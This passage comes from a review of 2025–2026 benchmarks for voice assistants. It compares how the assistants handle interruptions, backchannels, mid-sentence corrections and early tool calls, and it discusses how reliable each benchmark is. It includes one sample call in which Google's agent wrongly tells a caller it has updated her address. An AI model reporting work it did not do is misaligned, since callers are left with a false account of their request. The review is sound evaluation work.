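| Stop latency when interrupted | 1.42 s | 1.16 s | 2.20 s | 2.25 s | 0.23 s |

Among the commercial systems, GPT-4o Realtime stopped for almost any voice. It would probably have caught "No, 40", but it also answered 91 per cent of the remarks meant for someone else. Nova Sonic did the opposite and talked through nearly everything, including 71 per cent of the genuine interruptions. Gemini Live ignored almost every remark to another person but answered 70 per cent of the background speech, even though the background voice was quieter and belonged to a different speaker.

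A "resumes" result can hide a false stop. GPT-4o Realtime went back to its answer after 70 per cent of backchannels, but on average it fell silent 0.21 seconds after the backchannel began and didn't speak again until 1.32 seconds after it ended. In most of these cases it probably stopped at the "mm-hm" and then continued where it left off, much like the MIT telephone system that said "um" and carried on. The user hears a gap of more than a second that doesn't show in the transcript.

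### Judging an interruption by its meaning

*FD-Bench* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, was another early automatic test that used synthetic speech. Its main contribution to later tests is two measures: how often a system stops when it shouldn't, and how long it takes to stop when it should. Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, adopted both for SID-Bench, which uses recordings of real conversations in English and Chinese.

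SID-Bench times an interruption from the first word that expresses something new, which may come well after the user's first sound. If a user says "Mm-hm, yeah, but not before Friday", the interruption starts at "but". Language models find that word in the transcript, and alignment software finds when the user said it. Stopping at "mm-hm" counts as a false stop, even though the user was about to interrupt. Of the 3,700 clips, 1,200 begin with a backchannel that leads into an interruption like this. Another 1,000 contain only backchannels or fillers, and 500 contain noise or near-silence.

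Xia and colleagues combine both kinds of error into an average penalty, measured in seconds. Suppose the assistant has planned ten seconds of speech, and the user begins to object with six seconds left:

- If the assistant stops 0.4 seconds after the objection begins, the penalty is 0.4 seconds.
- If it never stops, the penalty is the six seconds of unwanted speech.
- If it stops too early, at the "mm-hm", the penalty is the full ten seconds.
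- If there was only an "mm-hm" and it kept talking, there is no penalty.

| System | Delay after a genuine interruption | False stops, as a share of all clips | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice activity detector (VAD) alone | 0 s | 84.0% | 3.63 s |
| Freeze-Omni's detector | 0.17 s | 53.2% | 2.13 s |
| FireRedChat, with a VAD built to resist noise | 1.05 s | 47.6% | 2.63 s |
| Moshi (no Chinese clips) | 2.52 s | 11.8% | 3.19 s |
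| Xia and colleagues' detector | 0.39 s | 12.4% | 0.71 s |

Their detector uses a small language model that processes the user's speech as it arrives. It signals a stop only after judging three times in a row that the user is interrupting. This suggests that a separate detector can use meaning without being slow. The detector had an advantage, though, because Xia and colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used Qwen models to label the test, and trained the detector on data labelled in much the same way. The delays aren't fully comparable either, because the researchers timed the detectors by when they reacted and Moshi by when it fell silent.

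The ranking also depends on treating a false stop as the loss of a whole turn. The simple detector's average of 3.63 seconds comes almost entirely from its false stops, at roughly 4.3 seconds each. If the assistant could recover from each one in one second, the average would fall to about 0.84 seconds. Xia and colleagues' detector would also improve and would probably still come first, but by a much smaller margin. For a payment, the weights should arguably be reversed, since six seconds of unwanted speech matters much less than sending the wrong amount.

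Moshi's results vary widely between tests. On SID-Bench it made false stops in only 1 per cent of the English conversations, though it also stopped in 168 of 300 clips that contained little more than breathing or microphone hiss. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* it handled only 6 per cent of backchannels correctly. This is partly because SID-Bench records whether the model stopped, while v1.5 scores what it said afterwards, and Moshi usually said something irrelevant or nothing at all. That doesn't explain why its average delay in stopping was 2.52 seconds in one test and 1.16 in the other.

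### Whole calls with a task to finish

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests timing within complete customer-service calls. It comes mainly from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. In each task, a simulated caller asks for something such as an exchange or a new flight. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the caller the required information.

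A language model writes the caller's words, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The simulation runs in 200-millisecond steps, and both sides can speak during any step. It can pause between steps to give the caller's model time to run. Every two seconds while the agent is speaking, the model decides whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

Each task runs under two conditions. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, with no background noise. The realistic condition adds other accents, traffic or chatter, lost fragments of audio, coughs, interruptions, backchannels and remarks such as "hold on". Ray and colleagues tested models that Google, OpenAI and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. The timing figures below come from the realistic condition.

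| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Stops within 2 s of an interruption | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Average time to stop | 0.86 s | 0.42 s | 1.15 s |
| Average time to answer a finished turn | 1.43 s | 1.39 s | 1.15 s |
| Starts before the caller has finished | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Ignores backchannels | 85% | 2% | 93% |
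| Ignores coughs and sneezes | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Ignores remarks to someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |

GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the same tasks by text. Much of the gap between it and the voice agents probably comes from reasoning, because GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed only 54 per cent. The best voice agent came close to GPT-4.1's score in the clean condition but fell well short of it in the realistic one.

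OpenAI's agent was the fastest when Ray and colleagues averaged the times for stopping and answering. But it scored only 6 per cent (the average of the last three rows) for ignoring sounds it should ignore. All three services use voice activity detection for turn-taking, and OpenAI's results are about what you would expect from a detector with a low threshold.

xAI's 93 per cent for backchannels may be flattering. Ray and colleagues count a false stop only if the agent falls silent within one second of the backchannel, but xAI's agent took 1.15 seconds on average to stop for a real interruption. A slow agent could therefore pass some of these checks without recognising the backchannel.

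### Why one score isn't enough

The same results show what happens when a company reports only how often its assistant stops for interruptions. Suppose a set of calls contains 100 interruptions and 300 backchannels, which is close to the ratio in the English telephone calls described earlier. The comparison includes two imaginary assistants.

| Assistant | Interruption score | Missed interruptions | False stops | Share of stops that were right |
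|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 0 | 300 | 25% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 0 | 294 | 25% |
| xAI | 75% | 25 | 21 | 78% |
| Google | 56% | 44 | 45 | 55% |
| Never stops | 0% | 100 | 0 | No stops |

OpenAI's agent has the best interruption score of the three, but in these calls it would behave almost exactly like a program that stops at every sound, and three out of four stops would be mistakes. A single accuracy figure wouldn't solve the problem, because an assistant that never stops would score 75 per cent (300 of 400 cases). Developers need to report both how often an assistant stops when it should and how often it stops when it shouldn't.

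### How much timing affects the task

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls on tasks that models could complete in easier conditions. They attributed 77 to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. Only 5 of those 77 came from missing the caller's speech or going silent. Reasoning errors caused 29, and mishearing caused 26, often when callers spelled out a name or an email address to prove who they were.

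Timing seems to matter more than those counts suggest. When Ray and colleagues added only interruptions, backchannels and similar sounds to the shop calls, OpenAI's success rate fell from 71 to 57 per cent and Google's from 45 to 33, while xAI's rose from 48 to 52. An interruption can make an agent lose track of a request even if it still responds, and the reviewers may have recorded such a failure as a reasoning error.

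One call to the shop, handled by Google's agent, shows these problems together. A caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct her address. When the agent asks which to do first, she cuts in with "Jigsaw first". The agent stops, then says nothing for five seconds, which would still count as a successful stop. Later it talks over her when she says "Yeah, that's it", but correctly carries on through an "mm-hmm". By the end it has made one of the four changes she needed, and has wrongly told her that it also updated the address on her orders.

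The test's standard for a correct reaction is debatable. In the same call, the caller says "Give me a moment", and the agent replies, "Sure, take your time." Ray and colleagues count this as an error because the simulation treats the remark as meant for someone else, but many people would have given the same reply. The low scores for ignoring remarks to others may therefore be partly due to phrases that a caller could just as well say to the agent.

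### Losses by accent

Accents reduced success rates more on average than noise or turn-taking did. Ray and colleagues reran the shop tasks with clean audio, changing only the callers' voices. xAI's success rate fell from 48 to 30 per cent and OpenAI's from 71 to 60, while Google's barely changed, from 45 to 44.

These figures probably reflect more than accent. The accented voices belong to five invented callers: an American woman in her eighties, and people from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India. The instructions for the synthesiser also make some of them hurried or distracted, and one sounds "far away". A fair test would vary only the accent and keep the voice, pace and distance the same. Ray and colleagues call the results indicative because the voices are synthetic.

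Even so, the differences between companies are useful to a business choosing a service. xAI's lead over Google disappeared on these voices, which a test with only American callers would not have shown.

### Scores near 100 per cent

Voice agents have improved quickly since the first of these tests. *τ-voice*, Sierra's page about its own test, reports that the best voice score rose from 30 per cent, for an OpenAI model of August 2025, to 67 per cent about eight months later, for an xAI model. The March results also predate GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released to developers in September, according to its announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

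Scores on tests that use short clips are now close to the maximum. On 30 November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a full-duplex model. According to the Chinese news report *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the model took over after 99.16 per cent of finished turns and continued after 96.94 per cent of backchannels. It also responded to 94.5 per cent of the interruptions in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, according to a second Chinese news report, *阿里发布全双工语音模型，对AI赛道影响有多大？* (智能生活手册, 2026).

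In the 2025 results for v1.5, no system reached 75 per cent on both interruptions and backchannels. If Qwen's backchannel figure comes from the same test, its model does well on both. That would be an advance, because it would show that an assistant can stop for interruptions and still talk through backchannels.

These scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The original *Full-Duplex-Bench* has 119 recordings of finished turns, so a score of 99.16 per cent means 118 out of 119. One more mistake would have lowered it to 98.3. With so few recordings, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95 per cent to almost 100. Two models that score 97 and 99 on this test may be equally good.

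Qwen's model averaged 83.65 across ten full-duplex abilities. If the three high scores above are among the ten and all ten are weighted equally, the other seven average only about 78.

Other developers' models have scored similarly well. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of tests published up to October 2026, reports that NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open full-duplex model, took over after every interruption and resumed speaking after 93 per cent of backchannels. *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (智东西, 2026) reports that an earlier Qwen preview scored 97.8 per cent for conversational fluency in May on a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

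Pauses are still harder for assistants to handle than interruptions. NemotronLabs VoiceChat wrongly took over in 15.3 per cent of pauses in one measurement and 25.5 per cent in another. D2, from the previous section, has the same weakness. Adding abilities can make this worse. In a system described by Negi and colleagues, training the model to call tools raised the rate of wrongful takeovers during pauses in real conversations from 53.2 to 68.2 per cent. The pause score may matter more for mid-utterance corrections than the interruption score.

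### Synthetic voices and single clips

Most interruptions in these tests come from speech synthesisers, because recordings of people interrupting assistants are scarce. Negi and colleagues reviewed 52 evaluations of timing, of which 24 used real human speech. Synthetic speech may not always make a test easier. In the original *Full-Duplex-Bench*, Gemini Live took over during 25.5 per cent of pauses in synthetic speech and 31.0 per cent in real speech, but Freeze-Omni took over during 64.2 per cent in synthetic speech and 48.1 per cent in real speech. TASTE2 VoiceBot, the assistant with a separate detector described earlier, made far more mistakes on pauses in real speech. A developer therefore can't correct for synthetic speech by subtracting the same few points from every score.

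Recorded users, like the artificial ones in training data, can't react when the assistant talks over them. SID-Bench's real conversations have the same limitation, and the people in them were talking to each other rather than to an assistant. People seem to correct machines less often than they correct each other, so they may also interrupt machines differently.

*MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) notes that most existing tests cover a single round of conversation. A model that handles one interruption may do worse after the fourth, when its history contains several unfinished answers. τ-Voice covers whole calls, but its simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most real customers. Only 24 of the 52 timing evaluations used long or multi-turn conversations, and a model can pass many of them without giving a correct reply.

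Some newer tests make it harder for an assistant to score well by always reacting the same way. TurnBench (Negi et al.) reports delays, missed turns and false alarms together. ECHO uses pairs of conversations in which the user says identical words over the assistant, but what was said earlier means the assistant should stop in one and keep talking in the other. An assistant gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always stops or never stops would score zero.

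## Tests of content in 2026: does the assistant take in what the user said?

Negi and colleagues found that few tests of interruption check the state of the conversation or the task afterwards. An assistant would do well on most timing tests even if it stopped speaking when the user said "No, 40", replied "Okay, 40 euros" and then read out a transfer of 50. The first test to check this state appeared in October 2025 and looked at corrections. By mid-2026, others also covered forgotten constraints, abandoned requests and procedures that never resumed.

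### Corrections from a spoken examiner

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, replaced the recorded user of their earlier tests with a second voice model, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which talks to the assistant live. This examiner works through a list of goals, such as booking a table and then giving the party size, and moves on only when the assistant has met the current one. In the correction tasks it changes its mind along the way, for example by ordering a cold coffee and then asking for a hot one. A language model reads the transcript and gives a mark:

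- 5 if the assistant notices the correction, acknowledges it and fully applies it
- 4 if it acknowledges the correction but never clearly mentions the new value again
- 3 if it acknowledges the correction and then doesn't respect it
- 2 if it notices the correction but doesn't clearly acknowledge it
- 1 if it doesn't respond to the correction at all

An assistant that says "hot, got it" but then orders a cold coffee scores 3, while one that orders a hot coffee without comment could score 2. That ranking seems backwards for any task that involves spending money.

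| Average correction mark | Fast examiner | Slow examiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| Moshi | 2.88 | 3.46 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.74 | 3.50 |

The fast examiner may cut in as soon as the assistant has met a goal, while the slow one waits for it to finish or pause for a long time. Moshi and Freeze-Omni handled corrections clearly better with the slow examiner, and GPT-Realtime did about equally well with both. This was an early hint that interruptions make it harder for weaker models to use what the user says. However, the marks are rough, as their correlation with human marks was 0.59 for corrections, the lowest of the five scales.

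### How EchoChain interrupts

The examiner also adapts to each assistant, so two assistants never face quite the same interruption. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues at Labelbox, a data-labelling company, raised this objection in *EchoChain* (April 2026) and built a test with fixed timing.

One language model plans a conversation, and another writes the user's lines and the interruption. Software reads them aloud in a voice cloned from an actor. In a listening test, people preferred the clone 97 times and the real recording 92 times, and heard no difference 51 times. The first exchange runs without interruption. After that, the software waits for the assistant to start speaking and plays the interruption after a fixed delay, the same for every model tested.

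Each interruption in EchoChain is created before the assistant speaks, so it can't respond to anything the assistant has just said. The test therefore covers users who change their minds or remember a constraint, but not users who hear the assistant get an amount wrong. The simulated users also never ask for a real booking, purchase or message, so a pass means that the assistant gave the right answer aloud.

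Human raters write a checklist for each conversation, and a model passes only if its reply meets every item. The best of the four models, Grok Voice Agent, passed 48.5 per cent of the 200 conversations, and the worst, Gemini Live, passed 16.5 per cent. The pass rates probably understate how well these models cope with ordinary interruptions, because the test deliberately uses hard cases: a conversation went to the raters only after a language model had flagged a failure by one of the assistants.

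### Three kinds of failure

Modi and colleagues use the term "contextual inertia" when an assistant fails to use new information from the user in its answer, even if it acknowledges that information. In their example, a user in a corner shop wants a crunchy, savoury snack and a drink, and must choose between barbecue crisps with ginger beer and beef jerky with iced black tea. Grok picks the crisps and ginger beer, and the user cuts in to say they can't have caffeine this late. Grok correctly replies that ginger beer has no caffeine and black tea does, but then switches to the jerky and tea. "Inertia" is an odd name for this, because Grok dropped a correct first answer, which looks more like an ordinary reasoning error.

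In "interruption amnesia", the assistant loses a constraint that it had been following. A user preparing for a conference call asks for every deadline in both Eastern and Pacific time, and the assistant complies. Later the user cuts in to change the order of the projects and move one deadline. OpenAI's GPT-realtime makes both changes but gives the new deadline only in Pacific time. Gemini Live gives that deadline in both zones but drops one zone from another project. (According to the transcript, it also converts 10 a.m. Pacific to 1 a.m. Eastern. The raters passed this, perhaps because they could hear the recording.)

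"Objective displacement" means that the assistant responds to the interruption but drops the original request. In one example, a user practising a sales line asks where to pause and which word to stress, then cuts in to ask for a follow-up sentence "too". Gemini Live supplies the sentence and offers to practise the rhythm, but leaves out where to pause. The other three models answer both requests.

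In the transfer to Robert, an assistant with contextual inertia might say "Okay, 40" but still send 50. With interruption amnesia, it might send the right amount but forget that the user said "not before Friday". With objective displacement, it might add a payment reference as asked but never return to the payment.

| | Grok Voice Agent | GPT-realtime | Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | Gemini Live 2.5 Flash |
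|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations passed | 48.5% | 45.0% | 26.5% | 16.5% |
| Checklist items met | 85.5% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 64.8% |
| Contextual inertia | 42 | 29 | 73 | 38 |
| Interruption amnesia | 39 | 45 | 53 | 65 |
| Objective displacement | 16 | 35 | 16 | 64 |
| Other failures | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Half of Nova Sonic's failures were contextual inertia, but it seldom dropped the original request. Most of Gemini Live's failures were of the other two kinds. GPT-realtime's failures were spread more evenly, and Grok rarely abandoned a task. A developer could use these profiles to decide what to check after an interruption, such as whether the change took effect with Nova Sonic or whether the first request is still open with Gemini Live.

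The top two models differ by only seven conversations, too few to say which is better. The labels also seem to have changed slightly. *Introducing EchoChain* (Modi, 2026), a post from March, gave pass rates of 47.5 per cent for Grok and 44.0 per cent for GPT-realtime, which is two fewer passed conversations for each.

Nova Sonic and GPT-realtime met almost the same share of checklist items, but their pass rates are further apart because a single missed item fails the whole conversation. Nova Sonic missed only one item in 57 per cent of the conversations it failed.

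### The same content without the interruption

To test whether the models would have failed even without the interruption, Modi and colleagues compared the four models' replies in 48 conversations with and without it, using the same checklists. Failures fell from 92 with the interruption to 55 without it, a drop of about 40 per cent.

That is reasonable evidence that interruptions make things worse, but an unreliable estimate of how much. Voice models don't give the same answer every time. If a model fails a conversation on half of its attempts, rerunning a failed attempt will produce a pass half the time, whether or not anyone interrupts. According to the March post, the team's control was to replay conversations that had already failed, this time without the interruption. To rule out chance, they also needed to rerun the same conversations with the interruption left in, and they report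 no such run.

The control also made the task easier in one respect. Modi and colleagues say that the new information arrived after a complete response. The assistant had therefore already answered the original request and could hardly abandon it. That alone would eliminate some cases of objective displacement, even if the model was no better at handling updates. Only totals are available, and they don't show how many of the 37 failures that disappeared were of this kind.

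The sample also seems easier than the full test. If all four models answered all 48 conversations, they failed 48 per cent of the time when interrupted, compared with 66 per cent across the full 200. The 40 per cent reduction may not hold for the harder conversations.

The 55 remaining failures suggest that interruptions don't cause every failure in the table. A user who waited for the assistant to finish would still run into many of the same mistakes. The control also doesn't show which aspect of an interruption causes failures. Interrupting makes two voices overlap, leaves an answer unfinished and may leave the assistant with a wrong record of what the user heard, and the control removes all three at once.

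### IHBench and the return to a procedure

EchoChain's users mostly want advice. In IHBench, which Salimi and colleagues published in June 2026, the assistant must complete a fixed procedure, such as verifying a caller and booking a home inspection. The test has 45 invented calls from ten kinds of business, with 428 interruptions in total.

None of this happens in live audio. The model receives its instructions and the conversation so far, with the assistant's last message cut off where the user interrupted, and generates the next reply. Whether it would have stopped in time, or heard the user over its own voice, doesn't affect the result. This also made it practical to compare 27 configurations, including models that can't hold a live conversation. (Some are the same model with different reasoning settings.)

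Each reply gets two scores from a language model:

- For task fulfilment, the judge compares the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, and picks the one that better does what the procedure requires next. There are no ties, so 50 per cent means the two models are equally good.
- For recovery quality, the reply must meet all of two to four conditions written for that interruption.

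In one case, the assistant is reading back an email address when the caller says it has no hyphen. A reply that only confirms the corrected address isn't good enough, because the assistant had been about to send a summary there.

Different models led on the two scores. GPT Realtime 2 was best at task fulfilment, winning 73 per cent of its comparisons, but its recovery quality was only 62 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on had the best recovery quality, at 70 per cent, and won 59 per cent of its comparisons. GPT-4o Audio itself scored 65 per cent for recovery, so OpenAI's newer model was better at fulfilling the task but no better at recovering from an interruption.

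| Interruption | Cases | What a good reply does | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 105 | Answers it calmly and offers a way forward | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Impatience | 84 | Skips the explanation and moves on | 52% | 58% | 66% |
| New detail or question | 81 | Deals with it, then resumes | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Change of topic | 73 | Deals with it, then steers back | 76% | 78% | 82% |
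| Backchannel | 60 | Finishes the same sentence | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Correction | 25 | Uses the new value and carries on | 73% | 63% | 57% |

The figures for corrections are the least reliable, because 25 cases leave a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The software that planned the calls rarely found a natural place for callers to correct something they had said earlier. IHBench is therefore stronger evidence about how assistants resume a procedure than about how they handle corrections such as "No, 40".

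The judging seems sound enough for comparing models. A second judge from another company ranked them almost identically, and so did human raters on a sample of five. But people often disagreed on individual replies, with two raters reaching the same verdict on recovery only 73 per cent of the time.

### Why "mm-hm" causes so much trouble

Backchannels produced the largest differences between models. The GPT audio models continued properly in only 7 to 31 per cent of cases. Otherwise, they restarted the sentence, said something like "Glad you're following along!", or moved on to something else. Gemini 2.5 models continued properly in 62 to 68 per cent of cases, but the newer Gemini 3 and 3.1 models did so in only 13 to 32 per cent. OpenAI's live models also got worse, from 31 per cent for GPT Realtime to 13 per cent for version 1.5 and 16 to 19 per cent for version 2.

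Without the backchannels, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass about 73 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 71, which reverses their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower overall score therefore doesn't mean that newer models recover worse in general.

IHBench is also strict, because the assistant has to resume at the exact word where it broke off, without repeating or acknowledging anything. GPT-4o Realtime did much better on backchannels in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, where any return to the earlier answer counted. In IHBench the assistant has always already stopped talking, and stopping for a backchannel would itself be a mistake in a live call. The low scores therefore show how badly these models recover from a false stop, but IHBench doesn't measure how often they make one.

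A developer could avoid much of this without a better model by having the software keep the unplayed audio. If the user only said "mm-hm", the software can play the rest, so the language model doesn't have to continue an interrupted sentence. The telephone systems of 2000 and 2013 resumed their prompts in much the same way.

### What has changed since

EchoChain's pass rates for OpenAI and Google are out of date because both companies have released newer models. EchoChain tested GPT-realtime from August 2025 and a Gemini 2.5 live model. IHBench included GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and by October 2026 Dong and colleagues were testing GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI has since also released GPT-Live-1.

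Dong and colleagues tested newer models in live conversation. All four commercial models stopped after every interruption, but they took 1.6 to 2.4 seconds on average.

| | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks again after an interruption | 78% | 97% | 81% | 91% |
| Takes the interruption into account, when it speaks again | 90% | 79% | 84% | 85% |
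| Does both, as a share of all interruptions | 70% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Keeps talking when it should | 57% | 70% | 68% | 73% |
| Continues appropriately, when it keeps talking | 39% | 57% | 49% | 50% |

EchoChain selected conversations that had gone wrong and failed any reply that missed even one item. Dong and colleagues did neither, so the change from EchoChain's 45 per cent to 70 per cent here is not evidence of progress by OpenAI.

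The last row shows that once these models stop, they usually give a reply that fits what the user said, but they are much worse at changing an answer while still speaking it. When a brisk "Yeah. Yeah." called for a shorter answer, the models that kept talking shortened theirs only 4.5 per cent of the time, averaged over all models in the live part of the test.

Open models are further behind. Li and colleagues asked five of them questions about facts that users had given and later revised. Lychee-FD was the quickest to stop speaking, doing so within 0.8 seconds after 90 per cent of interruptions. It also gave the latest value most often, but only 25.5 per cent of the time. When asked to summarise all the current facts, no model covered more than about 2 per cent of them. The scoring matches particular words, so it may miss some correct answers, but that is unlikely to explain results this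 low.

### Possible causes

One cause has had a direct test in speech models, which is that the model misses the beginning of the interruption. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, examined the middle layers of PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model. While the user is talking, these layers predict the user's next words. While the model is talking, they mostly predict the model's own output. The researchers measured how far the model was attending to the user with

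$$S(t) = P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state at step $t$ and $u_{t+1}$ is the next piece of the user's audio. If the user starts speaking while the model is silent, $S$ rises almost at once. If the user interrupts, it takes seven or eight steps, or about 0.6 seconds. By then a user saying "No, 40" may already be on the second word.

To test whether this delay causes mistakes, the researchers interrupted the model with questions that put the essential word first, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when listening and when speaking. Adding this difference when the interruption began pushed the model towards listening, without any retraining. Correct answers rose from 28 to 45 per cent, and replies that mentioned the first word rose from 40 to 72 per cent.

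Since nothing else changed, the slow switch must cause some of the errors, but not all of them, because more than half of the answers were still wrong. A live assistant would also need to detect the start of the interruption before it could apply the correction. Nobody has shown that the commercial models in EchoChain have the same delay.

A second possibility is that models learn from whole turns. If nearly every training example pairs a complete user turn with a complete reply, training does little to teach a model to finish a broken sentence after the user says "mm-hm". Salimi and colleagues suspect a training gap of this sort. Dong and colleagues point out that replying after an interruption resembles ordinary question answering, while adjusting speech in progress does not. BayLing-Duplex's results are consistent with this explanation. Its training interruptions were new questions, and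 in Dong and colleagues' test it stopped 98.8 per cent of the time, but when it spoke again it took the interruption into account in only 16.6 per cent of cases. None of these groups has tested the explanation directly by training the same model with and without examples of partial corrections.

A wrong record of what the user heard could also cause a model to make mistakes, which is why developers cut the stored reply at the point of interruption. In IHBench, every model received an exact record and many still failed, so a wrong record isn't necessary for these failures, though it may cause others in live use.

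Li and colleagues tested a related remedy by attaching their ledger of current facts to the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. The share of latest values the model got right rose from 4.1 to only 8.7 per cent, and the model became slower to stop when interrupted.

The last candidate explanation is that the model tends to stick to text it has already generated. Researchers have tested this in text models, without interruptions. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's final answer usually stayed close to its previous one after new instructions, and that most failures in long conversations began in earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) links the effect to accumulated history and trains agents to prefer the actions they would choose if they saw only a short part of that history.

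This pull could explain some of the 55 failures that remained in EchoChain's control, but it explains the 37 that went away less convincingly. In the control, the assistant had finished its old answer before the update arrived, so there was more earlier text to pull on it, yet it failed less often.

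## Corrections that arrive after an action has begun

In the tests described so far, the user could usually correct a wrong answer with another sentence. That may not work when an assistant can book, buy and pay, because the wrong value may already have reached a bank or an airline. The risk is greatest with assistants that start work on a request before the user has finished making it.

### Why assistants act before the user has finished

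Assistants start working before the user finishes speaking so that they can reply sooner. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for a natural-feeling spoken reply at about one second, but reasoning and calling tools can add several seconds. A request also takes several seconds to say, so an assistant that works during that time has less left to do when the user stops.

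*Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares DuplexSLA, a speech model that writes tool calls while it listens, with a cascaded system. DuplexSLA averaged 85.56 per cent accuracy on 900 test cases, with a delay of 0.648 seconds. The cascaded system reached 91.33 per cent but took 2.77 seconds.

In the transfer to Robert, an assistant may call the bank's transfer function as soon as it hears the name. When the user adds "no, 40", the assistant has to stop a payment as well as change the amount.

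An assistant could understand the correction perfectly and send Robert 40 euros, but he would still end up with 90 if the original transfer had already gone through. *RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) therefore counts a stale execution even if the correct call follows.

Corrections also affect later steps that depend on the old value. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper who asks for two laptops and then changes the order to one tablet. To add an item to the basket, the assistant needs a product number from an earlier search. If it has already searched for laptops, it must also discard the laptop's number, or it will add the wrong product.

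Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which other software starts to depend on the assistant's interpretation. This can come before or after the user stops speaking. For example, an assistant can look up Robert's account while the user is talking and still hold the payment for several seconds after the user finishes.

### Full-Duplex-Bench v3

Lin, Chen and colleagues (April 2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested how voice assistants handle tool calls when people hesitate and change their minds. Twelve people recorded 100 requests based on scenarios, using their own words and mostly built-in microphones. The tools were stand-ins that immediately returned fixed answers and made no real bookings or payments.

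An assistant passes a recording only if it makes exactly the expected tool calls, with every value correct. It therefore fails if it makes a call with a value the user has replaced, even if it then makes the right call. GPT-4o checks the values and is instructed to accept numbers within 5 per cent, so a payment of 42 euros could pass when the user had asked for 40.

| System | Pass rate, all requests | Pass rate, self-corrections | Tool calls before the user finished |
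|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 0.600 | 0.588 | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 0.540 | 0.353 | 16.9% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 0.410 | 0.353 | 23.2% |
| Grok | 0.430 | 0.294 | 41.6% |
| Cascaded system | 0.450 | 0.176 | Not reported |

The self-correction scores are based on very few recordings. Lin and colleagues count 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every self-correction score is a multiple of 1/17, from 3 out of 17 to 10 out of 17. A single recording changes a score by almost 6 percentage points, and GPT-Realtime leads Gemini Live 2.5 by only two recordings. With a sample this small, GPT-Realtime's true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 78 per cent, and the cascaded system's from about 6 to 41 per cent.

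Lin and colleagues call self-correction the hardest challenge, and Gemini Live 3.1, Grok and the cascaded system did clearly worse on corrections than on requests in general. Corrections weren't the hardest for every system, though. GPT-Realtime did almost as well on them as on requests in general, and did slightly worse on requests with long pauses (0.556) than on corrections.

Early tool calls probably explain some of those failures. GPT-Realtime made the fewest early calls and handled corrections best, while Grok made the most and did worst of the five systems with a reported rate. But five systems are too few to establish a pattern, and an early call isn't always a mistake. If a user asks for a currency conversion and then a change to a card payment, the assistant can safely start the conversion while they describe the second task.

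In one recording, the user asked for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changed the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished, and searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime called it 2.55 seconds after the user finished, with both corrections included. Gemini's early search would have been harmless if it had then searched for Milan, but it didn't. If the tool had bought a ticket, a second call with the corrected details would not have undone the purchase.

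The cascaded system waited until 1.79 seconds after the request ended and still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues explain that its speech recogniser had finalised the original text before the correction arrived. Delaying the tool call doesn't help if an earlier component has already finalised the uncorrected text.

Gemini Live 3.1 also produced no speech in 22 of the 100 recordings, although it made tool calls in about 19 of those 22. This would be a serious problem with a real payment, because a user who hears no read-back isn't prompted to say "no, 40" and may not know that anything has happened.

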